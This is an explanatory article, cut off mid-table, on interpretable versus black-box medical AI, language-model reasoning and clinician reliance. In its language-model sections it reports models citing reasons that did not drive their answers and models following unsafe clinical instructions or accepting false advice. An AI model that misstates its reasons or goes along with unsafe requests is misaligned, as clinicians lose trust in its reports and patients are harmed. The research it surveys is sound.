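With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The ovarian hospital would have to count a missed cancer as nine errors. If all errors counted equally, the program would never recommend referral, because even women with both findings probably don't have cancer.

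Rudin's example of a readable model is a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences. It predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Models with fewer inputs also give staff fewer chances to make typing errors. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of records with 130 entries contain a mistake, compared with 6% of records with six entries.

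### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known case for readable models began with an American research project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one set of patients, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but the researchers decided the neural network was too dangerous to use.

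Another program in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to admit, it could have sent home patients who needed that care.

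Nobody saw this rule inside the neural network, but the researchers inferred that the network must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns they didn't know about. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive treatment, the network might have learned to send them home too.

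Testing on past patients would not have revealed the problem. The asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that predicted a low risk for them would have looked accurate. A trial in which the model decided which patients to send home might have revealed the problem, but only by harming patients.

Caruana and colleagues used the project's records of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They trained an additive model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on the rest. The model had a separate graph for each of 46 inputs and 10 pairs of inputs. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and an expert could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason, and the original project's researchers had missed both. The heart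 rate graph looked odd because the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120. For 91% of patients the entry was 0, apparently meaning that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it.

People found the error by reading the model, but correcting the graph requires medical knowledge because the data can't show how often asthmatic patients would die if hospitals sent them home. They noticed the asthma graph because it contradicted what doctors believe, and they could easily have overlooked one that was wrong but plausible.

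The pattern was an error only for the hospitals' purpose. In his talk slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for a health insurer, which wants to know who will die under the usual care, whereas the hospitals wanted to know who would die if sent home. A careful reader of the project's plan could have noticed that mismatch without seeing any model, but would not have known that it affected people with asthma.

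### Whether readable models are less accurate

Caruana and colleagues compared additive models with two methods that combine many decision trees and are hard to read. They used the pneumonia data and a much larger set of records, from which the models predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUROCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
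|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive, single findings | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, which puts it level with the best additive model. So the researchers in the 1990s gave up some accuracy for a model they could read, while two decades later they could have used an additive model and kept that accuracy.

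The model for returns to hospital is readable only in a limited sense. It has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 graphs, while Rudin says a person can consider about seven things at once. Caruana and colleagues would show the doctor the graphs that matter most for one patient. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.93, the top four graphs all concerned the number of earlier hospital stays, over different periods. These graphs help explain that patient's score, but they don't let the doctor check the whole model.

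Rudin claims that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on records with meaningful entries, such as age or a blood result. The studies of heart attacks and leg clots described earlier mostly support her claim, and logistic regression also gave steadier estimates for individual heart attack patients. Rudin also suggests that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, a simple one is probably among them. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and a simple model could still be wrong about a patient for whom equally accurate models disagree.

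For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities to reach an answer. Such a network might identify a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows it was trained on. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from, though harder to train. But her example is of birds, and a radiologist would still have to work out what made the network rate two patches of lung as similar. The evidence for using a readable model is therefore much stronger for the ovarian model than for a chest X-ray classifier.

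Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Under a weaker version, developers would have to report how accurate a readable model was on the same task. A hospital could ask for that comparison before buying a system.

### The case for a tested black box

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons removed as much of the breast as they could because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They had higher rates of lung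 cancer and death than the comparison group, and researchers stopped the trial early.

A hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate black box should be able to explain how patients benefit. Suppose the black box catches 180 of 200 ovarian cancers and the readable model catches 172, with the same number of false alarms. Choosing the readable model then means missing eight more cancers, but doctors might act on its results more often. If they ignored the black box for 20 of the 180 women whose cancers it caught, and the readable model for 5 of its 172, then 167 women with cancer would reach a surgeon with the readable model and 160 with the black box. A hospital would have to measure whether doctors behave this way.

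In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to bring the trust, openness or protection from bias that people expect of them in decisions about individual patients. They prefer thorough testing across many different populations.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, from the same year, Babic, Gerke and colleagues say a post-hoc explanation gives doctors "ersatz understanding". A doctor feels she understands the model better, although the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the output. Such an explanation can also hinder an investigation after a mistake. They think regulators should ask for clinical trials of higher-risk systems instead, and that doctors should be able to try different inputs and see how the output changes.

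Babic and colleagues expect readable models to lose accuracy on images and genetic data, but still prefer them for some decisions. For example, they want everyone to know the rules beforehand when a model decides which patients get one of a limited number of dialysis machines, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

The case for relying on tests without an explanation depends on trials that are rarely done. Of the 1,357 AI devices in Lunde's search, only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients. For most of the others, a hospital that forgoes an explanation has no trial to rely on either.

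### What doctors owe patients

Holm argues that a doctor needs an explanation before she can justifiably use a black box's output, at least when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In his example, a system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. Her doctor can say that the system is accurate and list the side effects, but cannot explain why this operation should turn out better than the alternatives. The patient then has little to discuss or to base her consent on. Holm adds that the doctor remains responsible for the advice and so has to understand the evidence behind it.

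This account of what the patient lacks is convincing, but a heatmap or a list of SHAP values wouldn't tell her why surgery would help her. Those methods show only which inputs affected the output. The system's ranking also depends on how much weight it gives to survival compared with the effects of surgery, and she may weigh them differently.

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Søren Holm, not Sune), start from what the person asking doesn't know. They borrow an example from the philosopher John Passmore: "All men are mortal" doesn't explain why Jones died to an adult who wants to know what happened to Jones. They expect many patients to ask nothing. Others could have a wide range of concerns, and the paper concentrates on three, which the 58-year-old woman might put like this:

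- How sure are you that I need a surgeon? Her doctor would have to describe how accurate the model is and why she decided to follow it.
- My neighbour had the same symptoms and it was only a cyst, so why isn't mine? This calls for the evidence against the diagnosis she expected, which models often don't give.
- Who made this program, and did anyone check that it works for women like me? The answer lies in the developer's interests and the test results, and nothing inside the model would supply it.

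Ploug and Holm worked these questions out by reasoning, not by asking patients. They also mistakenly describe LIME as explaining a system in general, although it fits its formula around one patient. Their main point still holds, because LIME answers none of the woman's questions. If she thinks the result is wrong, she needs a way to contest it, such as a second opinion, more than she needs an explanation of the model.

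In the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI*, Melissa McCradden and the lawyer Ian Stedman argue that a good decision doesn't require an explanation of each prediction. In their view, a reasonable and legally defensible decision is based on all the evidence, considered in light of the patient's situation and wishes. The 58-year-old's doctor can justify a referral by pointing to the solid area, the raised CA125 and the family history, with the model's estimate as one more piece of evidence, even if she doesn't know how the model reached 0.14.

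Relying on tests of the software without an explanation works less well when its output is the only evidence. The junior doctor whose ECG software printed a diagnosis of a major heart attack could find no sign of one in the tracing. A doctor in that position can look for other evidence, such as a blood test. If there is none, she can tell the patient only how often the software has been right.

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

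A trial shows whether patients do better on average, but an average, like overall accuracy, can hide harm to some of them. For example, serious complications could fall from 10% to 8% overall, with the rate falling to 7% among the typical 90% of patients but rising to 17% among the unusual 10%. A doctor treating one of the unusual patients would be wrong to rely on the overall result.

Drug trials have this weakness too, so it isn't a reason to hold models to a stricter standard. But drugs differ from models in several ways. A tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, whereas the same sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different sites. A patient whose painkiller doesn't work will usually notice, but nobody can tell from one patient's outcome that the risk estimate was wrong. Doctors also tend to know something about how a drug behaves even when they can't explain its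 benefit. For example, if the kidneys remove a drug, doctors can expect trouble in a patient with kidney failure.

A readable model gives a doctor some knowledge of that last kind. If she can see that the ovarian model gives CA125 a large weight and has no input for endometriosis, she has reason to distrust a high estimate for a woman with endometriosis. With a black box, she would have to rely on someone having tested the model on enough women with the condition. A post-hoc explanation that listed CA125 first might give her the same hint, if it happened to reflect the model's workings accurately.

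### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. A developer can test a readable ovarian model and a black box on the same women to see whether the readable one misses more cancers. Researchers can measure whether explanations help doctors notice wrong outputs, and whether patients do better when their doctors have the model. Rudin's proposed ban covers only cases in which a readable model performs equally well, so her disagreement with Babic and colleagues about diagnosis is mainly over how often that happens.

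Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. Suppose a black box that allocated dialysis machines saved four more lives per 1,000 patients than a readable rule. Someone who cares most about preventing deaths would choose the black box, but someone who thinks patients have a right to know the rules in advance might not. Patients may also disagree. One woman with an ovarian mass may want whichever model misses the fewest cancers, while another may accept a slightly higher risk of a missed cancer to get a recommendation her doctor can explain step by step.

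## Language models: stated reasons, reworded cases and repeated runs

A language model will write out a reason for its advice whenever a doctor asks. If the 58-year-old woman's doctor types in a summary of the case and asks whether to refer her, the reply might recommend referral and give the solid area and the raised CA125 as the reasons. This explanation is easy to read, could be repeated to the patient and may be medically sound, but the recommendation may not have been affected by either finding.

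### How a language model differs from a risk model

The ovarian risk model has a fixed list of inputs, with no field for the ovarian cancer in the patient's mother and sister. A language model accepts whatever the doctor types, so she can include this family history. But with no form to fill in, she may forget to mention it.

Hospitals usually can't inspect a language model's training text. Most of the detectors described earlier compare a new patient with the training data, so hospitals can't apply them to language models in that form. Hospitals also can't rule out that the training text included a test case or an article about it. If it did, a right answer would be weak evidence that the model can diagnose new patients.

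The same summary can also get different answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random:

probability of token i = exp(score of i ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(score of j ÷ T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the hospital or the developer chooses. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the next word is "refer" with probability 0.7, "rescan" with 0.2 and "reassure" with 0.1. In ten runs, the doctor would get "refer" about seven times. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and close to 0 the model picks "refer" practically every time. Lowering the temperature this far makes the advice repeatable but adds no evidence for it.

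A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the model takes its own earlier text as input, but an explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced the answer. Either way, the stated reasons need not match what determined the answer. In 2023, Turpin et al. and Lanham et al. showed that even step-by-step reasoning can misrepresent why a model chose its answer.

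### Deleting a stated reason

The randomisation test for heatmaps requires access to the network's weights, which the owners of many language models don't share. Testers can change the input instead. They ask the model a question about a case, note which findings it cites, delete one of them and ask again.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this with 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers five answers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and five models that anyone can download, two of which (MedGemma and OpenBioLLM) have extra medical training. Each model wrote out its reasoning, listed the clinical concepts it had relied on, and chose an answer. The researchers counted a concept as driving the answer if the model changed its answer when they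 removed the concept's explicit mention.

By this definition, 23.3% of the cited concepts drove the answer, although the paper's figures for the separate models imply about 25%. The share was 31.8% for anatomical terms and 19.2% for symptoms. This difference is uncertain because the figures come from only 170 and 156 cited concepts, which a program sorted into categories by simple rules.

| Model | Questions right | Usual answer, in repeated runs | Cited concepts that drove the answer | Same answer after rewording |
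|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 92% | 25% | 84% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 83% | 28% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 92% | 33% | 86% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 91% | 13% | 86% |
| MedGemma | 87% | 96% | 23% | 90% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 73% | 28% | 49% |

The other 81% of symptoms may still have influenced the model. Suppose it in effect puts the 58-year-old's risk at 0.40 when the case includes her solid area, CA125 and family history, and at 0.15 when the solid area is left out. The solid area accounts for more than half of the risk, but the model recommends referral either way, so the test would show no effect. Exam cases often contain several clues to the same answer, and deleting one leaves the others in place.

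The test can also count reasons that didn't affect the answer. OpenBioLLM gave its usual answer in only 73% of repeated runs, so some of its answers would have changed with nothing deleted. Bolla and colleagues didn't compare the changes after a deletion with the changes from asking again. In their worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cites DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism among its reasons. The paper counts both as having driven the answer, but neither appears in the case as printed. If there was nothing to delete, the answer must have changed for some other reason, such as ordinary variation between runs.

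That variation may also explain the paper's most surprising result. On average, 39.8% of the concepts a model cited had driven its answer when the answer was wrong, compared with 21.2% when it was right. The more consistently a model answered a question, the smaller this share tended to be. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reach many right answers by shortcuts and then give plausible reasons. But models' answers tend to vary more between runs on questions they get wrong, and an answer that varies will often change after a concept is deleted, whether or not that concept mattered.

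A better test would run each version many times. Suppose a model recommends referral in 18 of 20 runs on the full summary, in 9 of 20 without the solid area, and in 17 of 20 without the woman's blood pressure. The fall from 18 to 9 is good evidence that the solid area affects the advice, but the fall from 18 to 17 could easily be chance. The tester could also write "no solid area" instead of deleting the phrase, since a summary that omits it doesn't show whether anyone looked for one.

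The study's exact percentages are uncertain, but it gives a doctor reason not to assume that a finding the model cites affected its answer. She can still treat the written reason as an argument, by checking in the chart whether the mass has a solid area and whether CA125 is raised, and deciding whether those facts justify a referral. If they do, it hardly matters for this patient how the model produced the recommendation. The danger is that she takes the written reason as proof that the model used her patient's findings, and expects it to do the same for the next patient.

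A second model that gives the same answer adds less support than it seems to. In the same study, pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8% (concepts on both lists as a share of all concepts on either). Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models agree without sharing reasons. However, a single model's lists overlapped by just 3% to 14% from run to run, so part of the mismatch may come from different wordings for the same concept.

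### Rewording a case without changing its medicine

The 58-year-old's doctor could write "mass 100 x 80 mm, CA125 raised" or "raised CA125, 10 by 8 cm mass". She could also make a typing error, put the family history first or last, or add that the patient is terrified. These differences don't change the risk of cancer, so ideally they wouldn't change the advice. A tester can also replace the right option in a multiple-choice question with "none of these", to see whether the model can reject the wrong options when there is no familiar answer to pick.

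The last column of the table shows how often each of the six models kept its answer when GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question three times. MedGemma kept its answer for 90% of the rewritten questions and OpenBioLLM for 49%. Some answers would have changed without rewriting. MedGemma gave its usual answer in 96% of runs on identical text, so rewording may have altered only a few of its answers.

The rewriting also sometimes changed the medical details. In one version of the newborn case, as printed, "distinct facial features" replaces the original's small jaw and cleft palate, and GPT-4o-mini switched its diagnosis from a hormone deficiency to a chromosome defect. A doctor given the vaguer description might also have changed the diagnosis. To measure sensitivity to wording alone, clinicians would have to check that every rewritten case kept the same medical content.

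*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of social pressure in a much larger experiment, which gave 20 language models instructions that conflicted with patient safety. In one case, a patient's discharge plan calls for blood tests within a week, and the model is then asked to reduce workload by not arranging them. The model has to choose among four actions, two of them unsafe. The instruction is either neutral or comes with one of six kinds of pressure, such as an order from a superior, a reminder that time is short, or an assurance that someone else will take responsibility.

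*Communications Medicine* published the study in September 2026. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that the study used 601 cases, 501 of them variants of 50 invented templates and 100 from real hospital records. He describes the models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, but the preprint lists a mix of proprietary, open-source and medically tuned models. The researchers presented each case in seven framings, each worded three ways, with either no safety reminder or one of three. They ran every combination ten times on each of the 20 models, which produced about 10.1 million answers in total.

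These are the shares of unsafe choices:

| Cases | No reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Invented | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| From hospital records | 46.6% | 24.5% |

Pressure had less effect than the paper's title suggests. Without a reminder, the models made unsafe choices in 14.3% of neutral cases and in 16.0% of cases that included an order from a superior. Most of the unsafe choices would therefore have occurred without pressure. They occur in neutral cases because those cases still contain the unsafe request.

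The source of the case made a much larger difference. Omar and colleagues suggest that unsafe requests look more legitimate when written in the routine language of real records. Skipping a follow-up visit may also be less plainly wrong than ignoring an allergy alert, which was among the invented cases. The study did not put the same questions to clinicians, so nobody knows how many would have gone along with the request.

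The reminder was a sentence telling the model to "verify or escalate rather than proceed" if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. It reduced unsafe choices in 19 of the 20 models. A hospital can add such a sentence, at almost no cost, to the standing instructions sent to the model with every question. Because one sentence can change a model's choices, a test of the model applies only to the instructions the testers used. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* reports that the researchers want hospitals to repeat safety tests after every model update.

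Other people's opinions can influence a model in the same way. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, cite a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. It was also susceptible to social anchoring, which means roughly that its advice could shift towards somebody else's view of the symptoms. They themselves tested OpenEvidence, a program for physicians, which tended to err on the side of caution. A good or bad result for one product is therefore weak evidence of how another will perform.

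Language models can accept false statements that look like ordinary medical text. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a test in which a discharge note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe their symptoms. Several models accepted this advice instead of flagging it as unsafe. The risk model would also accept a mistyped measurement, but a language model takes in whole notes and letters, where errors can enter in many more ways.

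### Repeated runs

Omar and colleagues ran every combination of model, case and wording ten times. Nordqvist reports that all ten answers fell into the same category for 80.4% of these combinations. The answers varied for the remaining combinations, nearly 200,000 in all, and some of these switched between safe and harmful choices. UA.News adds that the researchers shuffled the order of the options, so part of the variation may come from the order rather than the models' random choice of words.

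One safe answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe. Suppose a model recommends something dangerous for a certain kind of patient in 5% of runs. A tester who runs the case once has a 95% chance of missing this, and one who runs it ten times still has a 60% chance. Even ten safe answers in a row are compatible with a true rate of dangerous answers as high as 26%.

Many developers deal with variation by running the model several times and taking the most common answer. This makes the output more consistent, whether the model's usual answer is right or wrong. If the model is right in 80% of runs on a case, and the runs are independent, the majority of five runs will be right 94% of the time. If it is right in only 20% of runs, the majority will be right 6% of the time.

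A model can give the same wrong answer every time because all the runs share the same training and patient summary. If the model did not learn in training that endometriosis can raise CA125, it may recommend a cancer surgeon for a woman with endometriosis in ten runs out of ten. Running it again can change the words it picks but adds no information about her.

### How confident to be in one answer

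A hospital could use several signals to judge a single answer from a language model:

- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is.
- Token probability comes from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its diagnosis. If "acute appendicitis" consisted of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the score would be the square root of 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.73.
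- Agreement is how similar the answers are when the model works through the case several times.
- An evidence check asks the model whether the information collected so far is sufficient for a diagnosis.

Token probability is a flawed measure of a model's confidence in a diagnosis because it partly measures wording. A model may assign nearly all its probability to ovarian cancer but split it between the phrases "malignant ovarian tumour" and "ovarian cancer", so that each gets a low probability.

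*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared such signals on simulated consultations. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, is small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. It questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis. The patient's answers and the test results came from real records. The main set covered 551 patients and seven common acute conditions, and the model diagnosed 84.0% of the patients correctly.

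For the evidence check, the program hides the diagnosis and the reasoning, so that a persuasive argument can't influence the result. It then shows the model the history, examination and test results and reads off the probability it gives to each of five levels, from "not sufficient at all" (worth 0) to "fully sufficient" (worth 1). It also corrects for the model's leaning towards certain levels when the record is blank. If the corrected probabilities are 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.50, the score is

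0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.82

To compare the signals, the researchers ranked the patients by each one and looked at the half with the highest scores. They also measured how many patients the hospital could leave to the model if it wanted at least 98% of those diagnoses to be right:

| Signal | Consultations per patient | Right in the top half | Patients left to the model at 98% right |
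|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 89.8% | None |
| Evidence check | 1 | 98.9% | 60% |
| Agreement of five runs | 5 | 98.9% | 61% |

The top half ranked by token probability included about 28 wrong diagnoses, compared with only three when ranked by either the evidence check or the five runs. The evidence check needed about a fifth as much computing as the five runs. One consultation took around four minutes, so running five would be impractical while a patient waits.

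Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models' stated confidence is widely miscalibrated, and note that models often write the same few high numbers, such as 1.0 and 0.95. When they asked the model to rate how sufficient the evidence was with a number instead of the five levels, it gave more than 60% of patients either 1.0 or 0.95. A hospital that wanted 98% of the accepted diagnoses to be right could then leave anywhere from 40% to 60% of patients to the model, depending on how the hospital broke ties between patients with the same number.

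The signals did less well on harder cases. The percentages are again right diagnoses:

| Patients | All | Top half, evidence check | Top half, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven acute conditions (551) | 84.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Acute abdominal pain (599) | 81.5% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| Nine specialties (274) | 48.2% | 55.5% | 63.1% |
| Liver cancer, full record (181) | 92.3% | 98.9% | – |
| Liver cancer, no scan reports (181) | 79.0% | 84.6% | – |

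The figure of 63.1% comes from the 225 patients for whom all five runs finished.

The evidence check can miss a wrong diagnosis, as in the case of one patient with abdominal pain. Ultrasound had found gallstones and a little fluid around the gallbladder, and the correct diagnosis was an inflamed gallbladder. The model got this right in four of five runs, but its first run gave biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without inflammation. The evidence was sufficient, so the check gave a high score of 0.85 and would have let the wrong diagnosis through. The check's input doesn't include the diagnosis, so it can't detect one that doesn't fit the evidence.

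Running the model five times would have corrected that error, but not all the errors in the liver patients. When the researchers removed the scan reports, or only the radiologists' conclusions, the model still gave some patients in the top half the same wrong cancer diagnosis across repeated runs. The good result with full records is also less impressive than it looks, because all the accepted diagnoses were of the more common type of liver cancer, and over the whole group the model was no more accurate than a simple search of the scan reports for the names of cancers.

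Across the nine specialties, the model misdiagnosed 31 patients in all five runs, and 23 of them received five different wrong diagnoses. One patient with tuberculosis of the brain tested positive for it in three runs, yet each of those runs ended in a different wrong diagnosis. The disagreement between runs would at least have warned a doctor about this patient. But the model was often wrong even in the cases where its runs agreed most, as the overall figure of 63.1% shows.

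Agreement can therefore be a useful sign that an answer is right, even though Bolla and colleagues call consistency misleading. They were testing whether a model's stated reasons led to its answer, and a model can answer reliably while giving reasons that had little to do with the answer. How much agreement can be trusted depends on how good the model already is at that kind of case.

These results come from a single small model, which also played the patient, ran the evidence check and judged whether the diagnoses were correct. A larger model agreed with 99.5% of its judgements in the main set, so they were probably sound. But real patients are harder to interview than simulated ones. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues make a similar criticism of licensing exams in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, because the exams leave out many of the skills that clinical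 work requires. Qiu and colleagues warn that a hospital has to set the cut-off for the evidence score on its own patients and can't copy another hospital's. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of accepted diagnoses are right, the hospital would need 52 accepted cases with no errors.

The share of correct diagnoses in the top half rose from 55% to 86% when the researchers gave the consultations in the nine specialties to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a more capable model, and kept the small model for the evidence check. Using a larger model only for the check did not clearly improve results on the acute cases.

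## How clinicians act on explanations, confidence and warnings

A hospital could give the 58-year-old woman's doctor an estimate of 0.14, an interval around it, the findings that raised it, and a warning if the scan looked unfamiliar. Whether this helps the patient depends on how the doctor uses it. Researchers mostly study this with written cases, called vignettes, whose diagnoses they know. They add AI advice that is sometimes wrong and record what clinicians decide.

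### What has to be measured

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One doctor follows it every time, and another follows it selectively:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Second doctor | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |

The two doctors have the same average accuracy, but if a new scanner reduces the AI's correct answers to 50 in 100 and both doctors carry on as before, the first will make 50 correct decisions and the second 80. Studies therefore need to report separately how often clinicians accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, but not all do. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists a wide range of measures, including participants' own reports of whether they agreed with the AI.

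Asking clinicians how much they trust an AI doesn't reliably show how much they rely on it. In an experiment described below, physicians' ratings of an AI's reliability had no detectable relation to how closely they followed it. Clinicians' confidence can also be a misleading guide to their accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a small study, clinicians made the right decision 57% of the time with AI support and 67% without it, yet they tended to be more confident with it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

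### A biased model, with and without heatmaps

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) had caused it.

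Each clinician first judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap with each prediction. In three of the six cases, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which diagnosed pneumonia from signs of age, such as bone density. Its heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs.

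Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' diagnoses were right. With AI, the figures were:

| | Predictions alone | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model caused about one extra error in every nine diagnoses. Most of the extra errors were diagnoses of diseases the patients didn't have, according to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper. Adding heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 percentage points of accuracy lost. That could be chance, since the statistical range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, but the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. Jabbour told the newspaper that her team had made the heatmaps obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice. Heatmaps in ordinary use are rarely so clearly wrong. In the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, heatmaps for wrong findings looked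 much like those for right ones.

The result fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability*, summarise three earlier experiments with similar findings. In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues found that wrong AI outputs about skin cancer made clinicians at various levels of experience less accurate than they were without the tool. In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues found that wrong recommendations worsened clinicians' choice of antidepressants, most of all when the AI listed patient features that supposedly supported the recommendation. Also in 2021, Gaube and colleagues found that some clinicians accepted every wrong recommendation while others rejected every one.

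Jacobs's result supports the worry that a plausible explanation discourages doctors from checking. Jabbour's trial doesn't support it, because clinicians who saw heatmaps did no worse with the biased model than those who saw none. The results may differ because a list of the patient's own symptoms resembles a medical argument more than a highlighted patch of bone does. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether clinicians checked less carefully.

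### When outcomes contradict the AI

A doctor who uses a system for months also sees what happens to patients, which ought to expose bad advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

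The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100:

| | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 70 | 50 |
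| Working drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices made the labels look right. On average, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. At the programmed recovery rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the others would recover, only because more of the first group got the drug.

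This can't explain the second experiment, where treatment made no difference. A typical physician left 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. The physicians still believed that the drug worked, and worked better for patients with the favourable label. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier study of people without medical training.

People often overrate treatments for illnesses that usually clear up anyway, and neither experiment included a group without AI labels, so we can't tell how much of the belief in the useless drug came from the AI. But the labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the two kinds of patient.

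Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians had reason to defer to the AI. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and nobody told them whether the system had been validated. This justifies their early treatment decisions more than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In practice, doctors know more about the disease but usually learn the outcome later, if at all. If the hospital using the ovarian model followed up only the women it referred, it would learn little about cancers among women with estimates below 0.10.

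### Reasons written by a language model

A written argument gives a doctor more to check than a heatmap does. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

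| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
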